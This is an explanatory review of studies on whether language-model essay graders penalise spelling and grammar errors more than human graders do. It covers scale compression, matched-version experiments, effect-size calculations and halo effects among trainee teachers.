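One study analysed 2,389 essays by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, all answering the same TOEFL question. It measured their English proficiency separately, using school grades, reading and listening tests, and students' opinions of their own writing ability. Trained raters gave longer essays higher marks even after the analysis controlled for proficiency. This is some evidence of bias, but reading and listening skills don't show how well a student developed the argument in a particular essay.

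For a study of errors, adjusting for length makes sense under either explanation. If length reflects well-developed content, essays of equal length are closer in content. If raters simply like long essays, the adjustment removes that preference from the comparison. It doesn't remove the influence of the writer's skill, so a partial correlation of −0.25, or Llama 3's −0.45, could still come from a rater who deducts nothing for spelling.

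Random mistakes by the checkers weaken every scorer's raw correlation in the same proportion, so they can't explain why the correlations for people and GPT-3.5 have opposite signs. Extra false flags on good, detailed essays could explain it, because they would push the correlation upwards most for the scorers who best recognise good essays. On set 1, the two human raters agree with each other far more closely than either does with GPT-3.5.

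### Do newer models mark down good essays for small errors?

Mathew and colleagues, including Kundu and Barbosa, extended the work in March 2026 to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and Llama 2, 3 and 4 from Meta. They reused sets 1 and 7 and added 1,917 essays from DREsS, a collection of writing by undergraduates learning English as a foreign language. The DREsS essays answer 59 questions, and experts marked them from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and language. The table shows each model's agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

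| Scorer compared with human rater 1 | Set 1 | Set 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | (one rater only) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Agreement between model and human scores is weak throughout, and newer models don't consistently do better. It also varies between studies. GPT-3.5's scores on set 1 correlate with the first human rater's at 0.12 here but at 0.23 in the 2024 study, which worded the request differently. A correlation of −0.12 between errors and scores, measured with a single wording, could shift by a similar amount with another.

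Mathew and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies of essays in other languages. Gaggioli and colleagues found kappas near zero between several models and human markers on Italian university essays. Seßler and colleagues found that OpenAI's models followed teachers' ratings of German school essays more closely than open models did, but tended to overrate the content. Both results describe agreement with human markers, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from spelling and grammar errors.

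Mathew and colleagues read essays that the models and human raters had scored very differently. They concluded that the models are too generous to short, undeveloped essays that address the question, and too hard on minor errors in long, well-developed ones. LanguageTool flagged at least one problem, most often in spelling, in every essay with the top human mark. The models often gave these essays lower scores and mentioned the errors in their feedback.

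The flags are weak evidence, because even an average set 1 essay gets about nine from Aspell alone, including false ones. The analysis of the top essays gives the share of flags in each category, such as spelling or punctuation. It doesn't compare the error rates of top essays the models marked down with those of top essays they marked correctly.

### Scale compression

The same paper contains a rival explanation for the low scores. Mathew and colleagues subtracted the human score from the model's score for each essay and grouped the differences by human score. In general, the models scored weak essays higher than the human rater did and strong essays lower, and the difference fell roughly linearly as the human score rose. The researchers call this compression of the scoring range. A model that rarely uses the ends of the scale will underrate the best essays whether or not they contain errors.

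In the 2024 study, Llama 2 never gave a set 1 essay more than 4 out of 6, so it underrated every essay that deserved a 5 or 6, including any with perfect spelling. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 never gave a 6 either.

Compression doesn't require a fixed ceiling. If a straight line describes how a model's scores rise with the human scores, its slope is

slope = r × (spread of the model's scores / spread of the human scores)

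For Llama 2 on set 1, the slope is 0.59 × 0.66 / 0.84, or about 0.46, so each extra point from the human rater goes with less than half a point from the model. Llama 2's average score was 3.62 and the human rater's was 4.26, so the line predicts a model score of about 4.4 for an essay the rater gave a 6, and about 2.6 for one given a 2. The model seems to score strong essays too low and weak ones too high, even though the calculation uses no information about errors.

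A second human rater shows a milder version of the same effect. The two raters' scores correlate at 0.72 and have almost equal spreads, so the regression line predicts that the second rater will give about 5.5 to essays that got a 6 from the first. Some of those essays got a 6 because the first rater was in a generous mood or liked the topic, and the second rater has no reason to repeat that. When the first rater gives full marks, the second can only agree or score lower. A fair test of the models would therefore compare their shortfall on top essays with the second rater's.

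### What the sample essays show

One example in the paper is a set 7 story about waiting for a new puppy, which got 12 out of 12 from both the human rater and Llama 2. GPT-5 mini gave it 9, taking two points off for conventions and one for style. GPT-4.1 gave it 7, but only two of the five lost points were for conventions, and the rest were for ideas, organisation and style. The rubric for set 7 includes conventions, so some deduction may be correct if the story contains real errors. However, some of the story's oddities come from anonymisation, such as "@CAPS1't control yourself", where the student probably wrote some form of "can't".

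In another example, anonymisation and transcription seem to explain much of the gap between the human and model scores. The human rater gave full marks to an essay that now consists of a few sentences about wanting to watch a film, broken up by question marks and placeholders. The typed version appears to have lost most of the student's text. GPT-5 mini gave it 3 out of 12, with feedback to remove the placeholders. From the scores alone, the model would seem to have marked down an excellent essay for poor conventions.

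The scores for an error-filled DREsS essay about hobbies are hard to explain if the models differ from people mainly by punishing errors more. The essay contains "Their health going bad!" and the run-together phrase "college studentMany college people", and the human marker gave it the minimum of 3 out of 15. The models could not have given it a lower total or a lower language mark than the human did, but all six gave it a higher total, from 4.5 to 7.5.

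### A better comparison with the same essays

Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing data sets can't settle the question about small errors, but comparing essays with the same human score partly separates the effect of errors from that of compression. Compression affects all essays with a human score of 6 alike, so if the models give lower scores to the ones with higher error rates, compression can't explain the difference.

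Suppose the human score is content minus *h* points per error, and the model's score is *k* times the result of taking *m* points per error off the content. Among essays with the same human score, those with more errors must have better content to make up for the human penalty. Each additional error then changes the model's score by

−k·(m − h)

The result is zero if the model and the human rater penalise errors equally, and negative if the model is harsher, so this comparison directly tests the claim that models punish errors more than people do. It would work best with the average of the two raters' marks, because a single rater's mark is noisier. Even then, essays with equal marks would differ slightly in quality. Those with more errors would tend to come from weaker writers whose marks were slightly too high by chance, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the models' extra penalty.

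## Do errors lower the score when the content stays the same?

In experiments with matched versions, a model judge scores a text before and after researchers add errors to it. The comparison is fair only if the errors don't change the content. *Style Over Substance* (2023), an early study of model judges, used GPT-4 to write new answers in the role of a language learner, so the answers with errors could also differ in content. Most later experiments alter an existing text instead.

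Results conflict on whether errors lower the score when the content stays the same. Two models from 2024 marked essays down for grammar errors despite instructions not to. But scores from a system built on GPT-5 hardly changed when a program garbled 30 per cent of the characters in students' answers.

### Penalties in essays, mathematics and programming

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions: 20 in mathematics, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 essay questions on social topics. They rewrote each answer in three ways. The first version had spelling, punctuation and grammar errors, including missing articles and run-on sentences. The second was casual and full of slang ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and the third imitated phrasing common among non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8").

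Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba scored all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The prompt asked them to grade the content and told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, style or informal language. Essays still lost marks in every version:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
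| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses are statistically significant. The only significant result among the 12 for mathematics and programming is Qwen's average deduction of 0.40 points for mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. The overall averages in the paper imply that spelling and grammar errors changed the average score in either subject by at most 0.05 points with Llama and 0.20 with Qwen.

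Because the prompt asked for whole-number scores, we can work out how individual essays' scores changed. Errors lowered Llama's scores by an average of 0.60 points, or 12 points in total over 20 essays. The effect size in the paper is only consistent with 12 essays losing one point each and eight losing nothing. With Qwen, six essays lost one point and 14 lost nothing. Informal language had a much more uniform effect, with Llama taking exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 essays.

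These patterns don't show whether Llama penalised only some essays. A judge that takes half a point off every essay and then rounds to a whole number will leave some scores unchanged and lower others by a full point.

The experiment has other limits. Twenty essays are enough to detect a large penalty but not to measure it precisely, and the researchers wrote the essays themselves instead of collecting them from students. They didn't report how many errors each version contained, so we can't calculate a penalty per error. Every request also included the instruction to ignore errors. Without it, the loss might have been the same or much larger than 0.60 points.

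The content may also have changed. Turning an essay into slang can remove a qualification or make a reason less clear, whereas "x = 4" in a mathematics answer survives almost any rewording. The researchers wrote the answers and set the reference scores themselves, so no outside grader confirmed that the versions were equally good. This is a serious problem for the 1.90-point loss, because the informal versions changed the wording throughout. The relevant figures here are 0.60 and 0.30, because the versions with errors come closest to isolating surface errors, although some of those changes may have affected the wording too.

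### Garbled letters in a test of personal skills

Walsh and Ivan, who work for Acuity Insights, tested a scoring system for the situational judgement test that the company runs, in which students explain how they would handle a problem at work or college. A model from the GPT-5 family first checks the answer for features chosen in advance, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict. A regression formula then converts these features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers developed the system with 26,571 answers that trained people had marked.

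The experiment used 545 answers that covered the whole range of scores. A program edited each character with a fixed probability. Of these edits, 40 per cent were substitutions, 30 per cent deletions and 30 per cent insertions. When the probability of an edit was 30 per cent, "These results indicate that our scoring system" became "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv".

A character rate sounds much milder than it is. If a program edits each character with probability *p*, a word of *n* letters contains at least one edit with probability

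1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a per-character error rate of 5 per cent, about 23 per cent of five-letter words contain an error (1 − 0.95⁵), roughly ten times the rate of misspellings in the ASAP essays. At 30 per cent, 83 per cent of five-letter words contain an error, and the word "collaboration" is spelled correctly about once in a hundred times.

| Characters edited | Five-letter words with any edit | Five-letter words with three or more edits | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
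|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.11 | |
| 5% | 23% | under 1% | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| 10% | 41% | 1% | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 88% | 24% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

The average score barely changes at error rates up to 30 per cent, and the slight rise at 10 per cent is probably chance. Between 30 and 40 per cent, the score falls by 0.74 points. The share of words with errors hardly increases over that range because most words already contain one, but the share with three or more edits doubles, and many of those words are unrecognisable. The drop therefore reflects lost content rather than a penalty for spelling.

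A system that gave every answer the same score would also seem unaffected by errors, so the researchers checked that this one responded to content. They paired each answer with a question about a different skill, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. Answers with half their characters edited scored almost the same, at 1.70.

Simpler wording lowered scores more than heavy misspelling did. GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers at several reading levels, in versions meant to keep their meaning. The simplest versions, at about a third-grade level, averaged 2.89, a loss of 0.22 points. Heavy misspelling, with 30 per cent of the characters edited, lowered the average by only 0.13. However, the simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals, so they may have left out some of the content.

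### Two ways to calculate Cohen's *d*

Jadhav and colleagues report a *d* of 1.19 for Llama's loss of 0.60 points on essays with errors. Walsh and Ivan report a *d* of −0.11 at 30 per cent. These effect sizes differ about tenfold in magnitude, but the two papers calculated them differently.

For matched versions, the two formulas are:

d (changes) = average change / standard deviation of the changes

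d (scores) = average change / standard deviation of the scores

Jadhav and colleagues' results fit the first formula. Twelve essays lost one point and eight lost nothing, so the average drop is 0.60 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.50. Dividing the unrounded figures gives 1.19. Walsh and Ivan call their statistic a paired Cohen's *d*, but their results fit the second formula. At 40 per cent, the average score falls by 0.87 points and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.23. Dividing the two gives 0.71, compared with the reported 0.70.

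The first formula measures how consistent a change is as well as how large it is. Llama's *d* for informal essays is 4.25, which Jadhav and colleagues call rare in behavioural research. It is so high because nearly every essay lost two points. If all 20 had lost exactly two, the standard deviation would have been zero and *d* infinite. The formula can also give a smaller change a higher *d*. Non-native phrasing lowered scores less with Qwen (0.90 points) than with Llama (1.35), but Qwen's *d* is higher (2.92 against 2.30) because its deductions varied less.

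When both versions have the same spread of scores, the two statistics are related by

d (changes) = d (scores) / √(2(1 − r))

Here *r* is the correlation between the original and altered scores, which Walsh and Ivan don't report. Their 0.11 at the 30 per cent rate would become 0.25 under the first formula if *r* were 0.9, and 0.55 if *r* were 0.98. The same loss could therefore count as negligible or medium depending on the formula.

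Score losses are better compared as a share of the scale's range, because a 1-to-10 scale spans nine points and a 1-to-5 scale spans four.

| Change to the text | Judge | Loss in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors in essays | Llama 3.3 | 0.60 | 7% |
| Spelling and grammar errors in essays | Qwen 2.5 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Informal language in essays | Llama 3.3 | 1.90 | 21% |
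| 5% of characters edited | GPT-5-based system | 0.05 | 1% |
| 30% of characters edited | GPT-5-based system | 0.13 | 3% |
| 40% of characters edited | GPT-5-based system | 0.87 | 22% |

By this measure, Llama's penalty for errors is about twice the GPT-5-based system's loss at 30 per cent, and Qwen's is about the same as that loss. The comparison is rough, since a judge may use only part of its scale. But the essays with errors were readable, while the answers at 30 per cent were barely legible, so it took far more damage to lower the GPT-5-based system's scores by a similar amount.

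### Misspellings and agreement with human marks

Other experiments measure whether errors make a judge agree less with people. Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, studied an older kind of software that learns from marked answers which sequences of words or letters go with which marks. They used ASAP's collection of short answers to ten questions on science and literature, which is separate from its essays.

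The researchers first corrected the students' misspellings by hand, and the software's quadratic weighted kappa with the human marks stayed at 0.68. They then added misspellings to between 10 and 50 per cent of the words. Agreement fell substantially when the software used only whole words, because it couldn't connect a misspelled word with the correct one. It fell much less when the software also used short letter sequences, since a misspelling such as "expirment" still shares "exp", "men" and "ent" with "experiment".

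Random misspellings did more harm than students' real ones. Real misspellings tend to recur (students wrote "streched" 117 times in the answers to one question), so they had often appeared in the software's training data. Errors in nouns, verbs and other content words also did more harm than errors spread over all words, because content words carry most of the information that earns marks.

These error rates are much lower than most of those in Walsh and Ivan's experiment. If words have five letters, misspelling 10 per cent of them is equivalent to editing about 2 per cent of the characters, and misspelling 50 per cent to editing about 13 per cent. The word-only software therefore got worse at error rates that the GPT-5-based system handled easily.

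Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, ran a similar test with Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the two models that marked down essays. The model received a science question, a reference answer, a rubric and a student's answer, and decided whether the student was right. Typos and the kind of errors that scanning software makes both reduced its agreement with the human marks, but replacing words with synonyms reduced it most.

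Agreement can fall without scores falling, because a typo that made Qwen accept a wrong answer would reduce agreement just as much as one that made it reject a right answer. Deng and colleagues also found that Qwen was generally more lenient than the human markers, often giving partial credit to irrelevant answers. Their results show that typos made Qwen less accurate, but they can't be used to estimate a score penalty.

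In all three experiments on language models, rewording had a larger negative effect than errors. Informal language lowered essay scores more than grammar errors did, the simplest wording lowered scores more than editing 30 per cent of the characters, and synonyms reduced agreement more than typos did. This may be because rewording is more likely to change the content. Deng and colleagues examined two correct answers that Qwen had rejected after synonym replacement, and found that a bad synonym can change the meaning or make the sentence ungrammatical, in which case the lower mark may be deserved.

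*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite, that typos are more likely to disrupt a judge than changes of meaning, but it didn't test typos. It tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten student essays and on tasks about AI safety. In most of these tests, extra spaces, blank lines and indentation disrupted the scores more than paraphrasing did. An extra blank line is very different from a misspelled word, so the direct tests of typos are better evidence.

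### Typos and newer models

The GPT-5-based system is the newest in these experiments to have scored writing both before and after errors were added. Newer models have been tested on a different kind of judgement. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models 3,822 short passages, each about two named people, and asked whether the passage pointed to one of them or to neither. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina.

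The researchers then added errors and counted how often each judge changed its verdict. In the typo test, they misspelled about 30 per cent of words, skipping words of one or two letters. This is equivalent to editing roughly 7 per cent of the characters in five-letter words. Another test removed punctuation and capital letters, and a third combined typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation.

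| Judge | Release | Verdicts changed by typos | By lost punctuation and capitals | By all three kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | June 2026 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 12.3% |

The three open models ran in a mode that always gives the same verdict for the same input, so the errors must have caused their changes in verdict. Some of GPT-5.4's changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The two models from 2026 were clearly the most stable. Model size alone can't explain this, because Gemma 4 is only slightly larger than Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 but changed far fewer verdicts.

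Most of Llama's changes also went in one direction. Typos moved 240 of its verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people and two the other way. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 30 and 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole passage to conclude that it favours neither person, but can pick one from a single readable fragment.

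The experiment shows that newer models understand text with typos better, but not that they penalize typos less when grading. It measured whether the models' verdicts changed, not whether they gave the writing lower scores. A model could read every misspelled word correctly and still lower the writer's mark for the misspellings.

### Why do the results differ?

The essay experiment and the test of personal skills graded different things, using different models, scoring systems and kinds of added errors, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. But some of the experiments varied one factor while keeping others the same.

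The effect of errors clearly depends on the task. Jadhav and colleagues used the same models and instruction for all three subjects, and errors substantially lowered only the essay scores. A judge can check a mathematics answer or a program against a definite standard, but an essay has no single right answer, so impressions of the writing have more room to affect its score. However, it is also easier to change the content by accident when rewriting an essay.

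The model also matters, at least for reading misspelled words. Llama 3.1 changed its verdict about nine times as often as Gemma 4 on the same passages with the same typos. This difference in reading ability may explain part of the GPT-5-based system's stability. Difficulty reading the text can't fully explain the penalties from Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, because those models could presumably read an essay with ordinary grammar errors.

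The design of the scoring system may explain the rest. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 each gave a single overall score, which any aspect of the essay could affect. In Walsh and Ivan's system, the language model only identifies features of the answer, and the regression formula calculates the score from them. A misspelling can lower the score only if it changes which features the model identifies, for example by hiding a suggestion for resolving the conflict. This fits the results well, since the score stayed nearly level while the answers were readable and fell sharply when they weren't.

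Another finding suggests that the system matters. When Walsh and Ivan pasted a second copy of each answer after the first, their system's average score fell by 0.29 points. They cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which the same trick raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. Ravindran and Choi used a different scoring system based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Repeated text isn't a surface error, and because both the model and the design differed, the comparison can't separate their effects. But it shows that a result for one automated scorer may not hold for another.

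The kind of error may be just as important. Walsh and Ivan argue that random edits are a worst case because they lack the predictable patterns of human mistakes. This is right if errors lower scores by making words hard to recognise, and Horbach and colleagues found that difference between random and real misspellings. But errors could also lower scores by making the writer seem less able. A missing article or "there was crowds" is easy to understand but suggests a weak writer, while randomly replaced letters look more like a damaged file. If a judge reacts to signs of weak writing, a few ordinary grammar errors could lower the score more than thousands of random edits.

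Walsh and Ivan's experiment can't rule this out, because it didn't include grammar errors or error rates close to those of real students. Adding two or three typical student errors per 100 words to the same 545 answers would test it directly. Having GPT-5 also give each version of an answer a single overall score, without the feature list and the regression formula, could separate out the effect of the system's design.

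## Do errors lower the marks for content, and do human graders do the same?

A rubric with separate marks for content and conventions should keep spelling errors from affecting the content mark, but only if the grader can judge the two separately. Suppose the clean airship answer deserves 4 out of 5 for content and 5 for conventions, and the flawed answer deserves 4 and 3. A grader who gives the flawed answer 4 for content and 1 for conventions is too harsh on conventions, but the content mark is still right. If the grader gives it 3 for both, the errors have lowered the content mark, which is a halo effect.

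A school can correct a grader's constant harshness by adding a fixed number of points to their conventions marks, but no fixed correction removes a halo effect, because the loss depends on how many errors each student makes. Comparing a grader with other graders can reveal harshness, but showing that errors cause a halo effect requires matched versions with a separate content mark for each. Researchers have run such experiments on human graders since the 1960s.

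### The same essays with one or seven errors per 100 words

In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (2021), Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues asked 51 trainee English teachers in Kiel and Basel to mark four essays about whether technology makes people less independent. The writers were upper-secondary students who had learned English for five years. Two essays were strong and two were weak, and the researchers adjusted all four to between 450 and 465 words.

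They then made two versions of each essay, one with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. These rates were based on the averages for strong and weak essays in a larger collection, so both were realistic. The second version had about 27 more errors than the first. Each teacher marked four essays, two with few errors and two with many, giving each essay an overall mark on a six-level scale and seven trait marks on four-level scales.

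| Scale | Average mark, few errors | Average mark, many errors | Loss | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.99 | 3.32 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 1.40 | 2.52 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
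| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Each *d* value is the loss in score divided by the spread of the scores. The paper reports 0.86 for grammar and 1.10 for vocabulary, but its averages show that these two figures are swapped. It also reports 0.32 for support of arguments, but the value calculated from its averages is 0.40.

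The first two losses, in overall quality and spelling, are legitimate because both marks should reflect spelling. The other six scales should not have changed, but all except introduction and conclusion show a statistically significant loss. Jansen and colleagues suggest that teachers can judge an introduction and conclusion by looking at two specific places in the essay, which makes it easier to ignore errors elsewhere.

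Some of these losses are clearer evidence of a halo effect than others. A missing full stop runs two sentences together, which a teacher could reasonably treat as a grammar mistake, and "mobilephone" might count against a student's vocabulary. This overlap may explain why grammar and vocabulary scores fell the most. The drop in the score for support of arguments is clearer evidence, because a spelling mistake doesn't make a reason weaker. That score fell by 0.20 points, about a quarter of the 0.78-point gap between the strong and weak essays on the same scale.

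### Does a warning help?

In a second study, 66 other trainee teachers marked the same essays. Beforehand, 30 of them read that, according to research, spelling errors strongly influence how teachers judge a text. The other 36 were only asked to be balanced and fair. The table shows how many points the essays with many errors lost in each group.

| Scale | Loss after the request for fairness | Loss after the warning |
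|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Grammar | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Task completion | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Support of arguments | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Two column headings in the paper's own table seem to be swapped, and these figures follow the order that fits its statistical tests.

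The warning significantly reduced the halo effect on support of arguments, vocabulary and task completion, but not on the other three scales. Jansen and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a reduction. With ordinary two-sided tests, only the result for support of arguments would be significant.

The warned teachers gave the flawed essays higher marks for support than the other group did (2.65 against 2.39), but they also gave the clean essays lower marks (2.72 against 3.00). The lower marks for clean essays account for about half of the reduction in the gap between the two kinds of essay. This drop could be due to chance, since both groups were small, or the warning could have made teachers suspicious of good spelling.

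The direction of the halo effect is well established for trainee teachers, but the two studies also differ on its size. Without a warning, the score for support of arguments fell by 0.20 points in the first study and 0.61 in the second (7 and 20 per cent of the scale), although the essays were the same.

### Older experiments and experienced graders

Scannell and Marshall (1966) and Marshall (1967) asked teachers and students to mark a history essay on its content alone. The versions of the essay differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. According to Jansen and colleagues, essays with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower content marks than essays with three or fewer. By that standard, a human grader might well also take marks off the flawed airship answer, which has eight surface errors per 100 words.

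Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, collected 17 papers with experiments on how handwriting, spelling, grammar or printed text affects marks. Nearly all the experiments used matched versions. The review also cites a 1929 article by Sheppard, who described three ways a grader might react to a messy paper. The grader might stop reading and give it a low mark, skip it and give the mark the student seems to deserve, or read it to the end but think less of the answer. Only the last is a halo effect in the usual sense, but all three would produce the same low content mark.

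*Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) in which graders gave good content marks to a well-written text that didn't address the task, and poor content marks to an error-filled text that did. This happened even when the graders used a rubric.

Not every study has found that errors lower human graders' marks. In one experiment, 480 classroom teachers graded 16 versions of an exam essay, typed or handwritten, with identical content but between 0 and 18 spelling errors. The marks did not differ significantly.

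Most of the detailed results come from trainees, and professional raters might do better because they practise applying a rubric. *The Impact of Spelling Errors on Trained Raters' Scoring Decisions* (Choi and Cho, 2018) studied such raters, but it examined holistic scoring of second-language writing. A holistic score can't show a halo effect if it is supposed to cover spelling.

### Halo effects in ordinary school texts

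Altering a few essays makes the cause of any change in marks clear, but the result may depend on which essays were chosen. Trüb and colleagues instead used 34 unaltered stories by sixth-graders in their fourth year of English. Each of 200 trainee teachers marked four stories on nine criteria, including level of detail, vocabulary and spelling. Most of the trainees had never assessed English texts before. Two experienced experts had already marked every story on the same criteria.

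The researchers used the experts' nine marks to predict each of the trainees' marks. If trainees judged each criterion separately, their marks for detail would depend only on the experts' marks for detail. Instead, with all marks in standard deviations, the result was

trainee's mark for detail = 0.21 × detail + 0.17 × vocabulary + 0.14 × spelling + terms that were not significant

A difference in spelling therefore affected the mark for detail two-thirds as much as an equal difference in detail itself. Spelling significantly influenced seven of the eight other criteria. The exception was coherence, where its weight of 0.12 was nearly as large. The trainees' marks for communicative effect (how well the story engages a reader) had almost no relation to the experts' marks for it once the other criteria were in the equation. The experts' marks for communicative effect had a weight of 0.01, while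 spelling and coherence each had a weight of 0.14.

These weights could overstate the halo effect. The experts' marks are very good but contain some error, with agreement between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the criterion. If an expert underrates the detail in a strong writer's story, the equation will partly correct for this through the writer's good spelling, because strong writers tend to be good at both. Sixth-graders' spelling can also make a detail impossible to understand, in which case a lower mark is fair. But the pattern agrees with the experiments on matched versions, which aren't affected by errors in the experts' marks.

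Content can also influence the mark for language. Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues studied upper-secondary essays and, according to a summary by Trüb and colleagues, found that better language raised the marks for content and structure, and better content raised the marks for language and structure. So if a grader's content and language marks rise and fall together, errors may not be the reason.

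### Why spelling has so much influence

Spelling errors are easy to see and may take attention away from everything else. Furer et al. (2026), in *High and low-scope errors*, recorded the eye movements of 58 Swiss trainee teachers as they assessed eight texts. The researchers had planted spelling mistakes and problems with coherence or vocabulary. The spelling mistakes attracted more attention and affected the assessments, while the problems with coherence and vocabulary did neither.

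Furer et al. conclude that the trainees concentrated so much on spelling that they barely noticed the larger problems. This would also explain why their marks for content partly track spelling, since graders who miss weak coherence have to base the mark on something else. Alternatively, the planted coherence problems may have been too mild to notice.

Errors may also change what a grader thinks of the writer. *Modeling student evaluations of writing and authors* found that college students rating texts tended to form one overall impression of the writing instead of judging each trait separately. Their opinions of the writing and of its author were related, and they reacted more to low-level errors than to high-level ones. Model judges may have learned similar associations from human writing.

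### Are models too harsh on grammar?

The open models tested in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) gave lower grammar marks than people did. The study used three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, to mark almost 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has one overall mark per essay, ELLIPSE has six trait marks for each essay by an English learner, and DREsS has three trait marks per essay.

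The researchers tried two prompts. The short one gave only the trait names and the scale, and the long one added the full rubric. Llama 3.1 70B was the model that agreed best with people, and the table shows how far its marks were above or below the human marks on average. Each trait is marked from 1 to 5.

| Collection and trait | Difference from human marks, short prompt | Difference from human marks, full rubric |
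|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| DREsS, language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| DREsS, organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| DREsS, content | +0.18 | +0.02 |

With the short prompt, Llama marked grammar and conventions a full point too low, but its marks for cohesion and content were close to the human average. The harshness was so consistent that the researchers could detect it with five essays.

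The other models were harsher overall. On ELLIPSE, the larger GPT-OSS model's marks were about 1.5 points below the human marks, averaged over all six traits. That average doesn't show whether the gap was largest for grammar.

Giving the model more instructions didn't consistently help. The full rubric improved Llama's overall marks on ASAP 2.0, raising quadratic weighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 and reducing the average shortfall from 0.39 points to 0.05. But on ELLIPSE it lowered average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24. The gap between cohesion and grammar shrank from 0.92 points to 0.40, but mostly because the model marked cohesion more harshly. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits may interfere with one another.

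They also suggest that human raters forgive mistakes when the message is clear. Their prompts didn't mention the students' age or first language, so the models may have judged learners by the standard of educated native speakers. Repeating the test with one sentence about the writers added to the prompt would show how much of the harshness comes from leaving that information out.

None of these figures measures a halo effect. Errors could still have lowered some content marks on DREsS, even though the average was slightly above the human one. For example, if a model added 0.5 points to every content mark and took off 0.1 for each error per 100 words, its marks would be 0.2 points too high on average for essays that average three errors per 100 words, but students with many errors would still lose marks. The human content marks may also include a halo effect, so a model could match them perfectly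 and still be unfair.

### Do a model's trait scores move together?

If one overall impression determines every mark, an essay's scores on different criteria will be too similar. *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a Technical University of Munich summary of the study by Seßler and colleagues, describes this pattern in older models. Thirty-seven teachers and five models rated 20 German school essays on ten criteria. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave an essay very similar scores on all ten. OpenAI's later o1 model distinguished between the criteria more, much as the teachers did.

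Similar scores across traits aren't necessarily wrong, because good writers tend to do well on every trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tries to remove this real similarity before measuring halo. The study used 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. Each model scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times on five competencies.

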